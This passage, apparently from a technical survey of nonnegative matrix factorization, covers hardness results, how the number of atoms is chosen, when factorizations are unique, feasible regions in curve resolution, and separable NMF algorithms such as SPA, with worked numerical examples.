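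These examples rule out the simplest way to prove that r atoms are enough, writing the factors down as short fractions. Another kind of short proof might exist, so the examples don't show that computing the nonnegative rank is outside NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs. *Introduction to Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* concludes that it is outside NP, but Chistikov and colleagues say that their result leaves the question open.

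### The best approximate fit

Minimising the squared error on noisy data is easy with one atom, because the singular value decomposition (SVD), which gives the best fit without sign constraints, provides a nonnegative solution. With two atoms, the SVD still leads to the best NMF whenever its fitted matrix has no negative entries. Vandaele (2026) shows in *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that the remaining cases make the two-atom problem NP-hard, even if the entries of X are integers of moderate size. Exact factorization with two atoms, however, is easy. Vandaele also mentions an AI-generated proof of NP-hardness that Colbrook posted on 11 September 2026, which AI agents had checked but outside human reviewers had not.

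This affects the choice of r. The errors for two, three and four atoms come from the best fits that a local search found, so a drop in error may only mean that the search got closer to the best possible fit with more atoms.

### Too few atoms, too many, and how people choose

A factorization with too few atoms merges real components or leaves some out, according to *Automatic Model-Order Selection for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization via Column ℓ₂,₀ Regularization* (He and Gu, 2026). Using too many atoms produces redundant components and makes the result more sensitive to noise and to the starting point. In the Swimmer images, adding a seventeenth atom could split one limb between two atoms, and the fit would still be exact.

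Changing r can also change every atom. In principal component analysis, a larger r adds components and keeps the earlier ones, but *Uncovering Latent Patterns in Program-Associated Library Attendance through Background Adjustment* (2026) notes that NMF components are generally not nested in this way. For example, the best single atom for the samples (2, 1) and (1, 2) is (1, 1), which lies between them. An exact NMF with two atoms cannot include (1, 1), because nonnegative combinations of (1, 1) and one other atom never fall on both sides of (1, 1).

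Many users plot the error against r and look for an elbow where the curve flattens, but often there isn't one. In *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes* (2026), the error fell steadily from two atoms to ten. The researchers chose three because further gains were small, earlier work had found three patterns, and three are easy to interpret. The library study also used three, chosen by holding out events one year at a time and checking both the error on those events and the stability of the atoms.

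NMFk chooses r by stability. It factorizes many randomly perturbed copies of the data and looks for an r at which the atoms agree. *Whole body dynamic PET kernel reconstruction using nonnegative matrix factorization features* (2025) explains that beyond the right r, the extra atoms fit noise, and separate runs begin to differ. But runs can also differ at the right r if the factorization isn't unique. For the samples (2, 1) and (1, 2), one atom gives the same answer every time, while two atoms, the correct number, can give many answers, so stability alone would choose one atom. The PET study found that no single criterion worked best and combined several into a weighted score, with weights set by trial.

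He and Gu start with more atoms than necessary and add a penalty for every atom in use. As they raise the penalty, atoms drop out, and they use the increase in error at each step to decide where to stop. He and Gu prove that the method can recover the right number of atoms if the noise is at most a fifth of the smallest nonzero singular value of the clean data, but the proof assumes that rank and nonnegative rank are equal. They also report finding the reference number for Swimmer, which the theorem doesn't cover because Swimmer's rank and nonnegative rank differ.

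### Why uniqueness theorems assume that the ranks agree

When rank(X) = r, the atoms are linearly independent and every solution comes from some Q. To prove uniqueness, we therefore only have to rule out any Q that mixes atoms.

Dependent atoms can also make the codes ambiguous. In the 4 × 4 example with X = XI, the atoms are the columns of X. The point (1, 1, 1, 1) is the sum of the first and last atoms, and also of the middle two, so if it were added to the data, it would have two codes with no atom in common. *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* argues that topics with this ambiguity would be little use for sorting documents. Minimum-volume theorems also require independent atoms because dependent atoms span zero volume. Fu and colleagues assume that both factors have rank r, and *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered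 Condition* (2025) assumes that r = rank(X).

He and Gu call the equality a standard assumption that holds in most applications. *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* argues that any reasonable process for generating data from independent atoms would almost surely satisfy it. The equality fails for the Swimmer dataset, and overcomplete dictionaries, such as those of sparse autoencoders, violate it by design.

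Uniqueness doesn't require the nonnegative rank to equal the rank. The matrix of Chistikov and colleagues has rank 4, and they prove that its five-atom factorization is unique. Despite the hardness results, an exact NMF with r = rank(X) is enough to prove that the two ranks are equal, because the nonnegative rank is never smaller than the rank. If the smallest exact factorization found has r atoms and r exceeds the rank, proving that no smaller one exists requires a lower bound on the nonnegative rank, such as a fooling set of size r.

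## Measuring what remains undetermined: zero patterns and feasible regions

Suppose an exact NMF, X = WH, has r = rank(X) atoms. We can often tell that it isn't unique just by looking at its zeros. If it isn't, we then need to find how far each atom can move, a problem chemists have worked on for more than fifty years.

### The support test

The support of an atom is the set of measurements where it is positive. Its code support is the set of data points that contain it. Take two atoms, w₁ and w₂, and let g₁ and g₂ be the rows of H that hold their codes. Together they contribute w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ to X, and for any number ε

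w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ = (w₁ − εw₂)g₁ + w₂(g₂ + εg₁).

If w₁ is positive wherever w₂ is, then w₁ − εw₂ stays nonnegative for a small positive ε. The new codes are sums of nonnegative numbers, so this gives a second valid factorization with a different first atom. We can also add some of w₂ to w₁ and take the excess out of the codes:

w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ = (w₁ + εw₂)g₁ + w₂(g₂ − εg₁).

This works if every data point that contains atom 1 also contains atom 2. An atom can therefore move if its support contains another atom's support or its code support is contained in another atom's code support.

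Researchers have rediscovered this condition several times, according to *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022). A factorization with two atoms is unique if it meets the condition, but with three or more atoms, meeting it doesn't guarantee uniqueness. For example, the points (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) have two factorizations that both meet the condition.

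An atom without zeros fails because its support contains all the others. Gillis and Rajkó point out that the spectra of ground materials and images of faces usually have no zeros, so nonnegativity alone can't determine them. Gourieroux and Jasiak (2022), in *Structural Modelling of Dynamic Networks and Identifying Maximum Likelihood*, study how infections or defaults spread between groups. They assume both factors are strictly positive, so they estimate the whole set of possible factorizations instead of selecting one.

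Software often returns tiny positive numbers where the exact solution has zeros, so we have to choose a threshold below which an entry counts as zero. This choice can change the result of the test.

### Two substances, worked through

Multivariate curve resolution (MCR) means splitting measured mixtures into spectra and concentrations. Chemists call the freedom that remains after fixing order and scale rotational ambiguity, although the matrix Q that produces it need not be a rotation. An atom's feasible region is the set of values it takes across all exact nonnegative factorizations of the data. Lawton and Sylvestre worked out this region for mixtures of two substances in 1971.

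Suppose the true spectra at three wavelengths are (4, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 4), and we measure an 80/20 mixture and a 20/80 mixture:

x₁ = (3.4, 2, 1.6) and x₂ = (1.6, 2, 3.4).

The entries of each mixture sum to 7, so we can scale the atoms to sum to 7 as well. Every possible atom then lies on the line through x₁ and x₂, which consists of the points (1 + 3t, 2, 4 − 3t). The mixtures are at t = 0.8 and t = 0.2, and the line leaves the orthant at t = 4/3 and t = −1/3. The two atoms must have both mixtures between them, which gives these ranges:

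| | End nearest the data | True spectrum | End at the orthant's wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom 1 | (3.4, 2, 1.6) | (4, 2, 1) | (5, 2, 0) |
| Atom 2 | (1.6, 2, 3.4) | (1, 2, 4) | (0, 2, 5) |

Any atom from the first row works with any atom from the second. The concentrations depend on which pair is chosen, so the first mixture may contain anywhere from 53% to 100% of substance 1. But at this scale, the middle reading is 2 in every solution.

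The purest sample fixes the inner end of the range, and a zero fixes the outer end. If we had measured substance 1 on its own, the range would start at its true spectrum, (4, 2, 1). If its true spectrum had been (5, 2, 0), with no absorption at a wavelength where substance 2 absorbs, the range would end at that spectrum. Atom 1 is unique only if both conditions hold.

We can also narrow the range without fully meeting either condition. Adding a 95/5 mixture moves the inner end to (3.85, 2, 1.15). Adding a fourth wavelength, where the true spectra are 0.1 and 1, moves the outer end to about (4.33, 2, 0.67) at the original three wavelengths.

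### Why a single fit hides the range

Chemists usually fit the factors by alternating least squares (ALS). It solves for the codes with the atoms fixed, then for the atoms with the codes fixed, and repeats until the error stops falling. In the example, every pair of atoms from the table fits with zero error, so ALS stops at whichever pair it reaches first.

A common starting guess uses the purest samples as atoms. That guess already fits these data perfectly, so ALS would stop immediately and return two mixtures as if they were pure substances.

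Running an algorithm from many random starts reveals more. In *On the set of solutions of the nonnegative matrix factorization problem*, Neymeyr and Sawall simulated a reaction in which substance A turns into B and B into C, with 200 spectra at 251 frequencies. They ran four NMF algorithms 200 times each. The solutions scattered over the feasible region in a different pattern for each algorithm, so the spread of repeated runs depends partly on the algorithm and can miss parts of the region. Gillis and Rajkó likewise note that rerunning an algorithm can expose non-uniqueness but generally can't produce the full set of solutions.

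### Three substances

With three substances, the scaled atoms lie in a plane instead of on a line. Borgen and Kowalski described the feasible region for this case in 1985, using two polygons. The outer polygon is the slice of the nonnegative orthant that lies in the span of the data, and the inner polygon is the smallest convex polygon containing all the data points. Each factorization corresponds to a triangle that contains the inner polygon and lies inside the outer one, so a point is a possible atom if it is a corner of such a triangle.

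We can test a point p outside the inner polygon with a ruler:

1. Draw the two lines from p that just touch the inner polygon on either side.
2. Extend each line until it meets the boundary of the outer polygon, at points b and c.
3. The point p is feasible exactly when the triangle pbc contains the inner polygon.

No other triangle needs checking. If a wider angle at p works, we can narrow it to the two touching lines without losing any data, and extending those lines as far as possible only enlarges the triangle. A point strictly inside the inner polygon can't be the corner of a triangle that contains the data around it, so it is never feasible, and the region can have a hole in the middle.

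Neymeyr and Sawall varied the width of the peaks in their simulated spectra to see how overlap affects the feasible region. With narrow peaks, the region consisted of three almost point-sized pieces, one per substance. With wider peaks, the pieces were larger but still separate. With the widest peaks, they merged into a ring, so one substance's spectrum could change continuously into another's without leaving the region.

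A method called polygon inflation draws the region, starting from one computed factorization whose atoms are three points in it. From one of these points, the method searches left, right and down for the boundary, which gives a small triangle. It then moves the midpoint of each side to the nearest boundary point and repeats this where the polygon is still gaining area. To test whether a candidate point lies in the region, an optimizer looks for two other atoms that complete a factorization with it. The error shrinks with the square of the side length, whereas an earlier method that covered the boundary with small triangles had an error proportional to their size.

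### Larger problems and noisy data

With four substances, the region is three-dimensional. Neymeyr and Sawall prove that, for any number of substances, a ray from a certain central point given by the SVD meets the region in a single segment or not at all. This simplifies the search for the region, since it is enough to find the two ends of each segment.

For each substance, the MATLAB program MCR-BANDS searches for the solutions in which that substance contributes the largest and smallest shares of the signal, instead of mapping the region. In the two-substance example, substance 1 contributes between 26% and 74% of the total absorbance, and the true value is 50%. The two extreme solutions also contain the two ends of atom 1's range. With three or more substances, the extreme solutions don't always enclose every possible spectrum, because a spectrum's values at different wavelengths can reach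 their extremes in different solutions.

Laursen and Hobolth (2021), in *A sampling algorithm to compute the set of feasible solutions*, introduced a method for any number of atoms. They were concerned with cancer genomics, where researchers use NMF to infer which processes caused a tumour's mutations but, they say, often ignore non-uniqueness. Their algorithm repeatedly picks two atoms and moves one along the line through the other:

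w₁′ = (1 − λ)w₁ + λw₂.

Decreasing λ below zero moves w₁ away from w₂ until an entry of w₁ reaches zero, and increasing it above zero moves w₁ toward w₂ until one of atom 2's codes reaches zero. For the spectra (4, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 4), λ can range from −1/3 to 0.2, so w₁ ranges from (5, 2, 0) to (3.4, 2, 1.6), the same endpoints as before. The support test checks whether λ can move in either direction, and these limits give how far it can move. The algorithm draws a random λ within the limits and repeats the process from the new factorization until the range of solutions stops growing.

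Noise complicates all these methods because noisy data may have no exact NMF. Sawall, Andersons and colleagues adapted the algorithm to accept small negative entries in *Sampling-based computation of the sets of feasible solutions and feasible bands* (September 2025). They applied it to 208 infrared spectra of a reaction involving three rhodium compounds. The data had little noise, but after reduction to rank 3 no triangle fitted between the two polygons. They accepted negative entries of up to 1% of a profile's maximum. A larger tolerance gives a larger region, so the tolerance should be reported with the region.

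Sampling took 13.9 seconds on these data, compared with 9.2 seconds for polygon inflation. On data with four substances, sampling took 22.8 seconds and the ray method took almost 28 minutes. Sawall and colleagues acknowledge that sampling may trace some corners of the region less precisely.

### Narrowing the region with chemical knowledge

Chemists often know more than that concentrations and spectra are nonnegative. For instance, when substances leave a separation column one after another, the concentration of each should rise to a single peak and then fall, a property called unimodality.

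Let the two spectra be (4, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 4) again, and suppose that five successive samples contain these amounts:

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance 1 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Substance 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 6 |

The first and last samples are pure, so the inner ends of both ranges are at the true spectra. We can still move atom 2 outward by subtracting c times atom 1 from it, for any c up to 1/4. Substance 1's amounts then increase by c times those of substance 2. At c = 1/4, substance 1's amounts are 6, 12.75, 5, 6 and 1.5, with two peaks. Unimodality limits c to at most 1/8, which moves the outer end of atom 2's range from (0, 2, 5) to about (0.57, 2, 4.43).

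The shape of one substance's concentration curve thus narrows the range of possible spectra for the other substance. If the assumption were wrong, for example because substance 1 appeared twice, the same step could exclude the true solution.

Closure, the requirement that the amounts in every sample add up to the same known total, often rules out less. It mainly fixes the scale of the atoms. In the original two-mixture example, every pair of atoms from the table already gives shares that sum to one, so closure rules out none of them.

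Closure does narrow the region when some candidate atom can't satisfy it at any scale. Suppose the spectra are (4, 2) and (1, 1), again mixed 80/20 and 20/80. With nonnegativity alone, atom 1's second reading can be anywhere from 0 to 0.53 times its first, and the true ratio is 1/2. Closure also requires both atoms to lie on the straight line through the two mixtures, where atom 1's ratio always exceeds 1/3.

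### Some atoms fixed, others free

The data can determine one atom while leaving others free. Gillis and Rajkó call an atom identifiable if every exact NMF with r atoms contains it, up to scale. They turned an informal rule from chemistry into a theorem, which guarantees that atom k is identifiable if two conditions hold:

- Some data point consists of atom k alone.
- The rows of W in which atom k is zero form a matrix of rank r − 1.

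Nonnegative terms cannot cancel, so another factorization can build the pure data point only from atoms that are zero wherever atom k is zero. On the rows where atom k is zero, the data have rank r − 1, so at least r − 1 of the r new atoms must be nonzero somewhere in those rows. That leaves at most one atom to build the pure data point, and it must be a multiple of atom k.

Gillis and Rajkó give this example, with H = I so that the atoms are also the data points:

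```
W = [ 2  2  2 ]
    [ 1  3  1 ]
    [ 1  1  3 ]
    [ 0  2  2 ]
    [ 0  1  2 ]
```

Atom 1 is zero in the last two rows. The other atoms have entries (2, 1) and (2, 2) in those rows, which are linearly independent, so atom 1 is identifiable. Atoms 2 and 3 have no zeros, so they fail the support test and can move.

Without the last row, the two other atoms look the same on the only remaining row where atom 1 is zero, and a second factorization exists with the atoms (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 2). In this factorization, the first data point, (2, 1, 1, 0), is the sum of the first two atoms and not an atom itself.

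These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Another of their examples has three data points:

x₁ = (0, 1, 0.5, 0.5), x₂ = (1, 0, 0.2, 0.8) and x₃ = (1, 0, 0.8, 0.2).

An atom used in x₁ must be zero at the first measurement, and an atom used in x₂ or x₃ must be zero at the second. No atom can be zero at both, because the first two entries of every data point, and hence of every atom, have the same sum as the last two. So x₁ shares no atoms with x₂ and x₃. Since x₂ and x₃ need two atoms between them, only one is left for x₁, and that atom must be x₁ itself. The other two atoms have the form (1, 0, a, 1 − a), where a can be anything from 0 to 0.2 for one of them and from 0.8 to 1 for the other. Finding these two is the two-substance problem again, with the third atom already determined.

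Once we know an atom is identifiable, we can sometimes use it to show that others are too. We set aside every data point whose support contains that atom's support, because only those points could include it, and test the remaining atoms on the remaining data. Gillis and Rajkó combined these steps in an algorithm and tried it on a five-substance example from chemistry. It certified that the concentration profiles of two substances and the spectrum of a third are unique. The other profiles might still be unique, since the algorithm only checks sufficient conditions.

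They also factorized a collection of 9,394 documents with each number of topics from 1 to 100, and the algorithm certified every result as unique. But the certificates apply to the fitted matrix WH, not to the original word counts, which have a rank of at least 800 and therefore no exact factorization with 100 topics. The fitting method also takes its atoms directly from the data, so the pure-sample condition holds by construction.

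### Small moves and distant solutions

The support test moves one atom at a time, but sometimes atoms can only move together. Consider

```
W = H = [ 0  1  1 ]      X = WH = [ 2  1  1 ]
        [ 1  0  1 ]               [ 1  2  1 ]
        [ 1  1  0 ]               [ 1  1  2 ]
```

No atom's support contains another's, and the same is true of the code supports. Yet all three atoms can change direction together, for example to (0, 3, 2), (2, 0, 3) and (3, 2, 0). The data point (2, 1, 1) then has the codes 1/35, 11/35 and 16/35, and the other two data points have the same codes in a different order.

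Krone and Kubjas (2019), in *Uniqueness of nonnegative matrix factorizations by rigidity theory*, developed a test that covers joint moves. They adapted it from the study of whether frameworks of hinged bars can flex. A small change to a factorization replaces W with W + εWD and H with approximately H − εDH, where D is an r × r matrix. Positive entries stay positive for small enough ε, so only the zeros restrict D. Where W has a zero, the same entry of WD must not be negative, and where H has a zero, the same entry of DH must not be positive.

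A diagonal D only rescales the atoms. If no non-diagonal D satisfies all the inequalities, the factorization is "infinitesimally rigid", and no different factorization lies close to it. Linear programming can check this. The support test amounts to trying only those D with a single nonzero off-diagonal entry.

D has r² − r entries off the diagonal, and forcing them all to zero takes at least r² − r + 1 inequalities. Each zero in W or H supplies one inequality. A factorization with three atoms therefore needs at least seven zeros to be infinitesimally rigid, and the example has six. Even seven may not be enough, because the zeros must also be in the right places. Krone and Kubjas also found a factorization that is unique without being infinitesimally rigid, so a lack of infinitesimal rigidity does not prove that other solutions exist.

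Rigidity rules out only nearby alternatives. In Gillis and Rajkó's example without the last row, no small change to the original factorization can move atom 1, but a separate factorization doesn't contain atom 1. The sampling algorithm can't get from one factorization to the other because it moves atoms only through continuous ranges of valid solutions. Sawall and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since each atom stays in its own part of the region and needs no sorting afterwards. It also means a sampled region can be incomplete.

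Krone and Kubjas prove that extending the data can always remove such distant alternatives. If no other factorization lies nearby, adding at most r strictly positive rows to W and at most r strictly positive columns to H makes the factorization unique. Adding the point (3, 1, 1) did this for the points (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). But strictly positive additions can't prevent small moves, because only zeros restrict those.

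## Finding the atoms when pure samples exist

The codes in X = WH are separable if, for every atom, some data point consists of that atom alone. For example, each material in an aerial image fills at least one pixel, or each source in a sound recording plays alone at some moment. If we scale each atom to match its pure sample, r columns of H form the identity matrix, and the atoms are columns of X. We then only need to identify those columns, and nonnegative least squares gives the codes.

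If the entries of each code sum to one, every data point is a weighted average of the atoms. The atoms are then the corners of the data's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. The only other requirement is that no atom is a nonnegative combination of the others, because such an atom would be indistinguishable from a mixture.

This argument never uses the signs of the atoms, so *A Provably-Correct and Robust Convex Model for Smooth Separable NMF* (Pan, Leplat and colleagues, 2025) requires only H to be nonnegative. Separability requires the atoms to be data points, which stops us from pushing them outward forever, as nonnegative codes alone would allow. Rescaling the data to make the codes sum to one requires a nonnegative dictionary, so with signed atoms the codes have to sum to one from the start.

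### Picking the longest point

The successive projection algorithm (SPA) finds the corners one at a time:

1. Pick the longest data point.
2. Subtract from every data point its component along the one just picked.
3. Repeat both steps on what is left, until there are r picks.

Take the atoms (4, 0) and (1, 3), each with a pure sample, and an equal mixture of the two, (2.5, 1.5).

| Sample | Length | After the first subtraction | New length |
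|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 3) | 3.16 | (0, 3) | 3 |
| (2.5, 1.5) | 2.92 | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 |

SPA picks (4, 0) first and (1, 3) second. Least squares then gives the mixture the code (0.5, 0.5).

The first pick is always an atom, because an average is never longer than the longest vector being averaged. The subtraction turns that atom into zero and leaves all the codes unchanged. The remaining points are then averages of zero and the remaining atoms, so the same reasoning applies to the next pick. SPA also works if some codes sum to less than one, but codes that sum to more than one can make it pick a mixture instead of an atom. For example, if the mixture were twice as strong, (5, 3), its length would be 5.83 and SPA would pick it first.

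SPA needs only about r passes over the nonzero entries of X. Barbarino and Gillis (2024), in *On the Robustness of the Successive Projection Algorithm*, note that SPA selects the same columns as a 1965 pivoting method from numerical linear algebra.

The algorithm can't pick more atoms than the rank of W, because after that many picks every point has become zero. For a triangle in the plane, it finds two of the three corners. If the codes sum to exactly one, we can find one more corner by subtracting the first pick itself from every point, instead of each point's component along it. To find more atoms, *Successive Nonnegative Projection Algorithm for Robust Nonnegative Blind Source Separation* (2013) subtracts from each point the best nonnegative combination of the picks so far, which can find every corner of the hull in any dimension.

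### How noise affects the picks

Let ε be the largest length of the noise in any data point. Let σ be the smallest singular value of W, which is the shortest that Wv can be when v has length one. It is close to zero when the atoms are nearly dependent. Finally, let K be the length of the longest atom divided by σ. Gillis and Vavasis proved that if

ε ≤ constant × σ / (√r K²),

then for every atom SPA picks a sample within a constant times εK² of it.

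In the example, σ = √8 and K² = 2. If we replace the second atom with (4, 0.4), a near-duplicate of the first, K² rises to about 200. Barbarino and Gillis show that the K² factor is too pessimistic for two atoms. The error then grows only with K, which rises from about 1.4 to 14 here. They prove the same improvement for the first pick with any number of atoms, so the first pick is more reliable than the later ones.

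They prove that K² is unavoidable in the worst case once there are three or more atoms. One numerical example of their construction has the atoms (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.5, −0.1) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.1). SPA picks the first and removes its direction, which leaves (0.5, −0.1) and (0.5, 0.1) in the other two coordinates. These point in nearly the same direction, so a blend of them is almost as long as either one. If a sample is 81% the second atom and 19% the third, noise just over 0.003 that lengthens this sample and shortens the two pure ones is enough to make SPA pick the blend. The blend is about 0.10 away from the nearest atom, more than 30 times the noise.

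Preconditioning is a way to pull such atoms apart before SPA runs. If we knew W, we could multiply X by its left inverse, which would turn the atoms into perpendicular unit vectors. We don't know W, but we can estimate the inverse from the data in two ways:

- **Run SPA twice.** The first run's picks stand in for W, and the second run works on the transformed data. This tolerates no more noise than plain SPA in theory, but the error falls from εK² to εK.
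- **Fit an ellipsoid.** We find the smallest ellipsoid around the origin that contains all the data and stretch it into a ball. The error is again εK, and the noise limit improves to a constant times σ/(r√r).

One factor of K remains because the transformation also magnifies the noise. Barbarino and Gillis give examples in which both methods do as badly as these bounds allow.

A simpler precaution is to project the data onto their first r singular vectors before starting. According to *Smoothed Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), this filters out noise and typically improves the results.

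### Asking whether the other samples can rebuild this one

*Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* finds the corners by scaling every data point to sum to one, then using a linear program to check whether each point is an average of the others, leaving out exact copies. A point that is not such an average is called a "loner", and the loners are exactly the atoms. In the example, (2.5, 1.5) is an average of the other two samples, so it is not a loner. The point (4, 0) is a loner because no average of the others has a first entry above 2.5, and (1, 3) is a loner because no average of the others has a second entry above 1.5.

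With noise, an ordinary mixture near the edge of the hull could become a loner by accident, and two noisy copies of an atom could reconstruct each other, so that neither counts as a loner. The noise-tolerant test therefore ignores all samples close to the one being tested, which counts as a loner only if it lies clearly outside the hull of the rest. The method then groups the loners by distance and takes one from each group. Let α be the smallest distance from an atom to the hull of the other atoms, where distance is the sum of absolute differences. The method works if the noise ε is less than α²/(20 + 13α), and each chosen sample then lies within 5ε/α + 3ε of an atom. This allows noise up to 0.03 when α = 1, but less than 0.0005 when α = 0.1.

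Self-dictionary methods test all the samples at once. They look for an n × n matrix C with X = XC, so that the data serve as their own dictionary. For the samples (4, 0), (1, 3) and (2.5, 1.5), in that order, one solution is

```
C = [ 1  0  1/2 ]
    [ 0  1  1/2 ]
    [ 0  0   0  ]
```

Each column describes how to rebuild one sample, and the nonzero rows correspond to the atoms. Minimising the number of nonzero rows is hard, so a convex version minimises the sum of the diagonal entries instead. It caps the diagonal entries at one and requires every entry to lie between zero and the diagonal entry of its row, which limits how much each sample can help to rebuild others. Without noise or duplicates, a pure sample needs a diagonal entry of one because no other samples can rebuild it, while a mixture can have zero.

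The first linear program of this kind, Hottopixx (Bittorf, Recht and colleagues, 2012), fixed the diagonal sum at r. *Robust Near-Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Using Linear Optimization* gives an example of how this can go wrong, in which the atoms are r unit vectors and the only other sample is their average. The data contain no noise, but the user has to supply a noise level ε, and the program then allows a rebuilding error of 2ε. Each atom's diagonal entry can therefore fall to 1 − 2ε. Since the total must stay at r, the average's entry can rise to 2rε, which is larger than the atoms' entries once ε exceeds 1/(2(r + 1)), or about 0.045 for ten atoms.

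The paper's own program drops the fixed total, and in the same example it works for any ε below 0.5. It also returns the number of atoms, so the user can supply a noise level instead of r. If no other sample comes close to an atom, the limit on the noise is κ(1 − β)/15, which doesn't depend on r. Here κ is the distance from an atom to the cone of the others, and β is the largest share that one atom has in any mixture.

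### Comparing the guarantees

The first three rows of this table omit constant factors and measure noise by Euclidean length. The last two measure it by sums of absolute values, on data scaled to sum to one, so their numbers can't be compared with those in the first three.

| Method | Work | Noise allowed | Error in the atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA | r passes over X | σ/(√r K²) | εK² |
| SPA run twice | about twice as much | σ/(√r K²) | εK |
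| SPA after fitting an ellipsoid | SPA plus a semidefinite program | σ/(r√r) | εK |
| Loner test | about n linear programs | α²/(20 + 13α) | 5ε/α + 3ε |
| Self-dictionary program | one program with n² unknowns | κ(1 − β)/15 | ε |

The self-dictionary program has the smallest error, and it doesn't pick atoms in sequence, so an early mistake can't spoil later picks. *Memory-Efficient Convex Optimization for Self-Dictionary Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) calls such methods arguably more robust to noise for this reason. But for 100,000 samples, C alone takes 74.5 GB of memory. To reduce memory use, the paper proposes a Frank–Wolfe method, an optimizer that builds up its solution a few entries at a time.

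The factor 1 − β is a less obvious weakness. If some sample is 99% pure, the guaranteed noise limit is a hundred times lower than it would be with no near-pure samples, because the program can split an atom's weight between that sample and the pure one. Grouping nearby samples afterwards fixes this, but the guarantee then gets worse as r grows.

Pan and colleagues instead use the near-pure samples. They assume that several samples lie close to each atom, an assumption they call smooth separability, and minimize the sum of the squared diagonal entries. Squaring favors an even split, since four copies of an atom with weight 1/4 each give a sum of 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, while putting the whole weight on one copy gives 1. The method can then average the samples that share an atom's weight, which reduces noise. Earlier methods with the same aim required the user to choose how many samples to average,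 usually the same number for every atom. Pan and colleagues determine these numbers from the data, prove that their method recovers the atoms under noise, and report that it compares favorably with existing methods on synthetic and hyperspectral data.

### Six variants on the same data

Barbarino and Gillis compared six versions of SPA in four experiments on synthetic data with ten atoms. The first two experiments used 40 measurements, 100 random mixtures and random noise. The atoms were well-conditioned in the first, but in the second their largest singular value was a million times the smallest. The other two experiments were adversarial. Their only mixtures were the 45 midpoints between pairs of atoms, and the noise pushed these midpoints away from the center of the data but left the pure samples unchanged. The last experiment had only nine measurements, so the ten atoms were linearly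 dependent.

The experiment used 51 noise levels, with 30 matrices at each. The table gives the highest level at which each method found every atom in all 30 matrices. A "shifted" method subtracts the first pick from all points. A "centered" method subtracts the mean of the data and then adds a constant extra coordinate, which moves the atoms further from linear dependence.

| Method | Well-conditioned | Ill-conditioned | Midpoints | Midpoints, dependent atoms |
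|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA | 0.136 | 0.000005 | 0.182 | 0 |
| Shifted SPA | 0.136 | 0.000019 | 0.174 | 0.017 |
| Shifted SPA, then swaps that enlarge the volume | 0.136 | 0.000019 | 0.263 | 0.100 |
| Centered SPA | 0.136 | 0.000019 | 0.166 | 0.017 |
| SPA run twice | 0.136 | 0.000019 | 0.380 | 0 |
| Centered SPA run twice | 0.136 | 0.000019 | 0.417 | 0.302 |

On easy data, plain SPA did as well as any other method. A second run more than doubled the tolerance on the midpoints, and when the atoms were dependent, only centered SPA run twice did well. Processing all 6,120 matrices took about ten seconds on a laptop, so there is little reason not to use the better version. No variant did well on the ill-conditioned atoms, where even the best methods had a tolerance about 7,000 times lower than in the first experiment. Centered SPA run twice has no proven guarantee yet, and the paper leaves tests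 on real applications to future work.

*Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Using Powered Ratio-of-Norms Regularization* (2026) adds a penalty based on a ratio of norms. Averaged over 50 trials at each of 20 noise levels, it reports substantially better noise tolerance on midpoint data and competitive results elsewhere. But the method needs tuning. On one of the two types of data, the settings that worked at low noise stopped working at higher noise, so the paper used a second set. A user who doesn't know the noise level wouldn't know when to switch.

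### How failures look

When two atoms are nearly identical, picking one leaves only a short remainder of the other. With the atoms (4, 0) and (4, 0.4), SPA picks the second, and the remainder of the first has length about 0.4. If the noise is similar in size, the next pick is close to arbitrary. It is therefore worth recording the remaining length of each atom when it is picked, and distrusting any pick whose length is not well above the noise.

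SPA can select an outlier as an atom, because an outlier can also be a corner of the data. Suppose a faulty measurement adds the sample (0, 4) to the original example. SPA now returns (4, 0) and (0, 4) and misses the atom (1, 3), which it represents as 25% of the first and 75% of the second. The fit is still exact and the codes sum to one, so the mistake can't be detected from the fitting error.

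Outliers are easier to detect when they lie outside the span of the atoms. Add a third measurement that is zero for all three original samples, and let the faulty sample be (0, 0, 5). SPA with r = 2 picks it first, then (4, 0, 0), and fits (1, 3, 0) badly. *Successive Projection Algorithm Robust to Outliers* (2019) guards against this by checking that each pick substantially reduces the error across the whole dataset. The self-dictionary program allows another test, which rejects a sample if its row in C is zero apart from the diagonal entry. The outlier has a diagonal entry of one but fails the test because it contributes to no other sample. The two atoms pass because each contributes one half to the mixture. This test also rejects a real atom if no mixture contains it.

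If one component has no pure sample, the result depends on how many corners its mixtures create. Let the atoms be the three unit vectors, with pure samples of the first two only. If the third appears in only one sample, (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the data still have three corners. SPA returns that sample in place of the third atom, and the reconstruction error is zero. If the third appears in two samples, (0.3, 0, 0.7) and (0, 0.3, 0.7), the data have four corners and SPA can return only three. If it leaves out the second of these samples, ordinary least squares would rebuild that sample exactly, but with a code of −0.3 for the first atom. With nonnegative codes, the error is about 36% of the sample's length.

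A slight impurity matters less, because a sample that is 98% pure can be treated as a pure sample with a little noise, and the bounds above still apply. The minimum-volume criterion, which doesn't need pure samples, also works in this case. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) proves that the criterion's error is then at most proportional to the noise plus a term that measures how far the codes are from separable.

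### Checking separability afterwards

The examples suggest first refitting all the codes, constrained to be nonnegative and sum to one, and looking at each sample's error separately. A few samples with large errors may be corners that the method left out, and an average over thousands of samples would hide them. In exact data, more than r loners rule out separability with r atoms.

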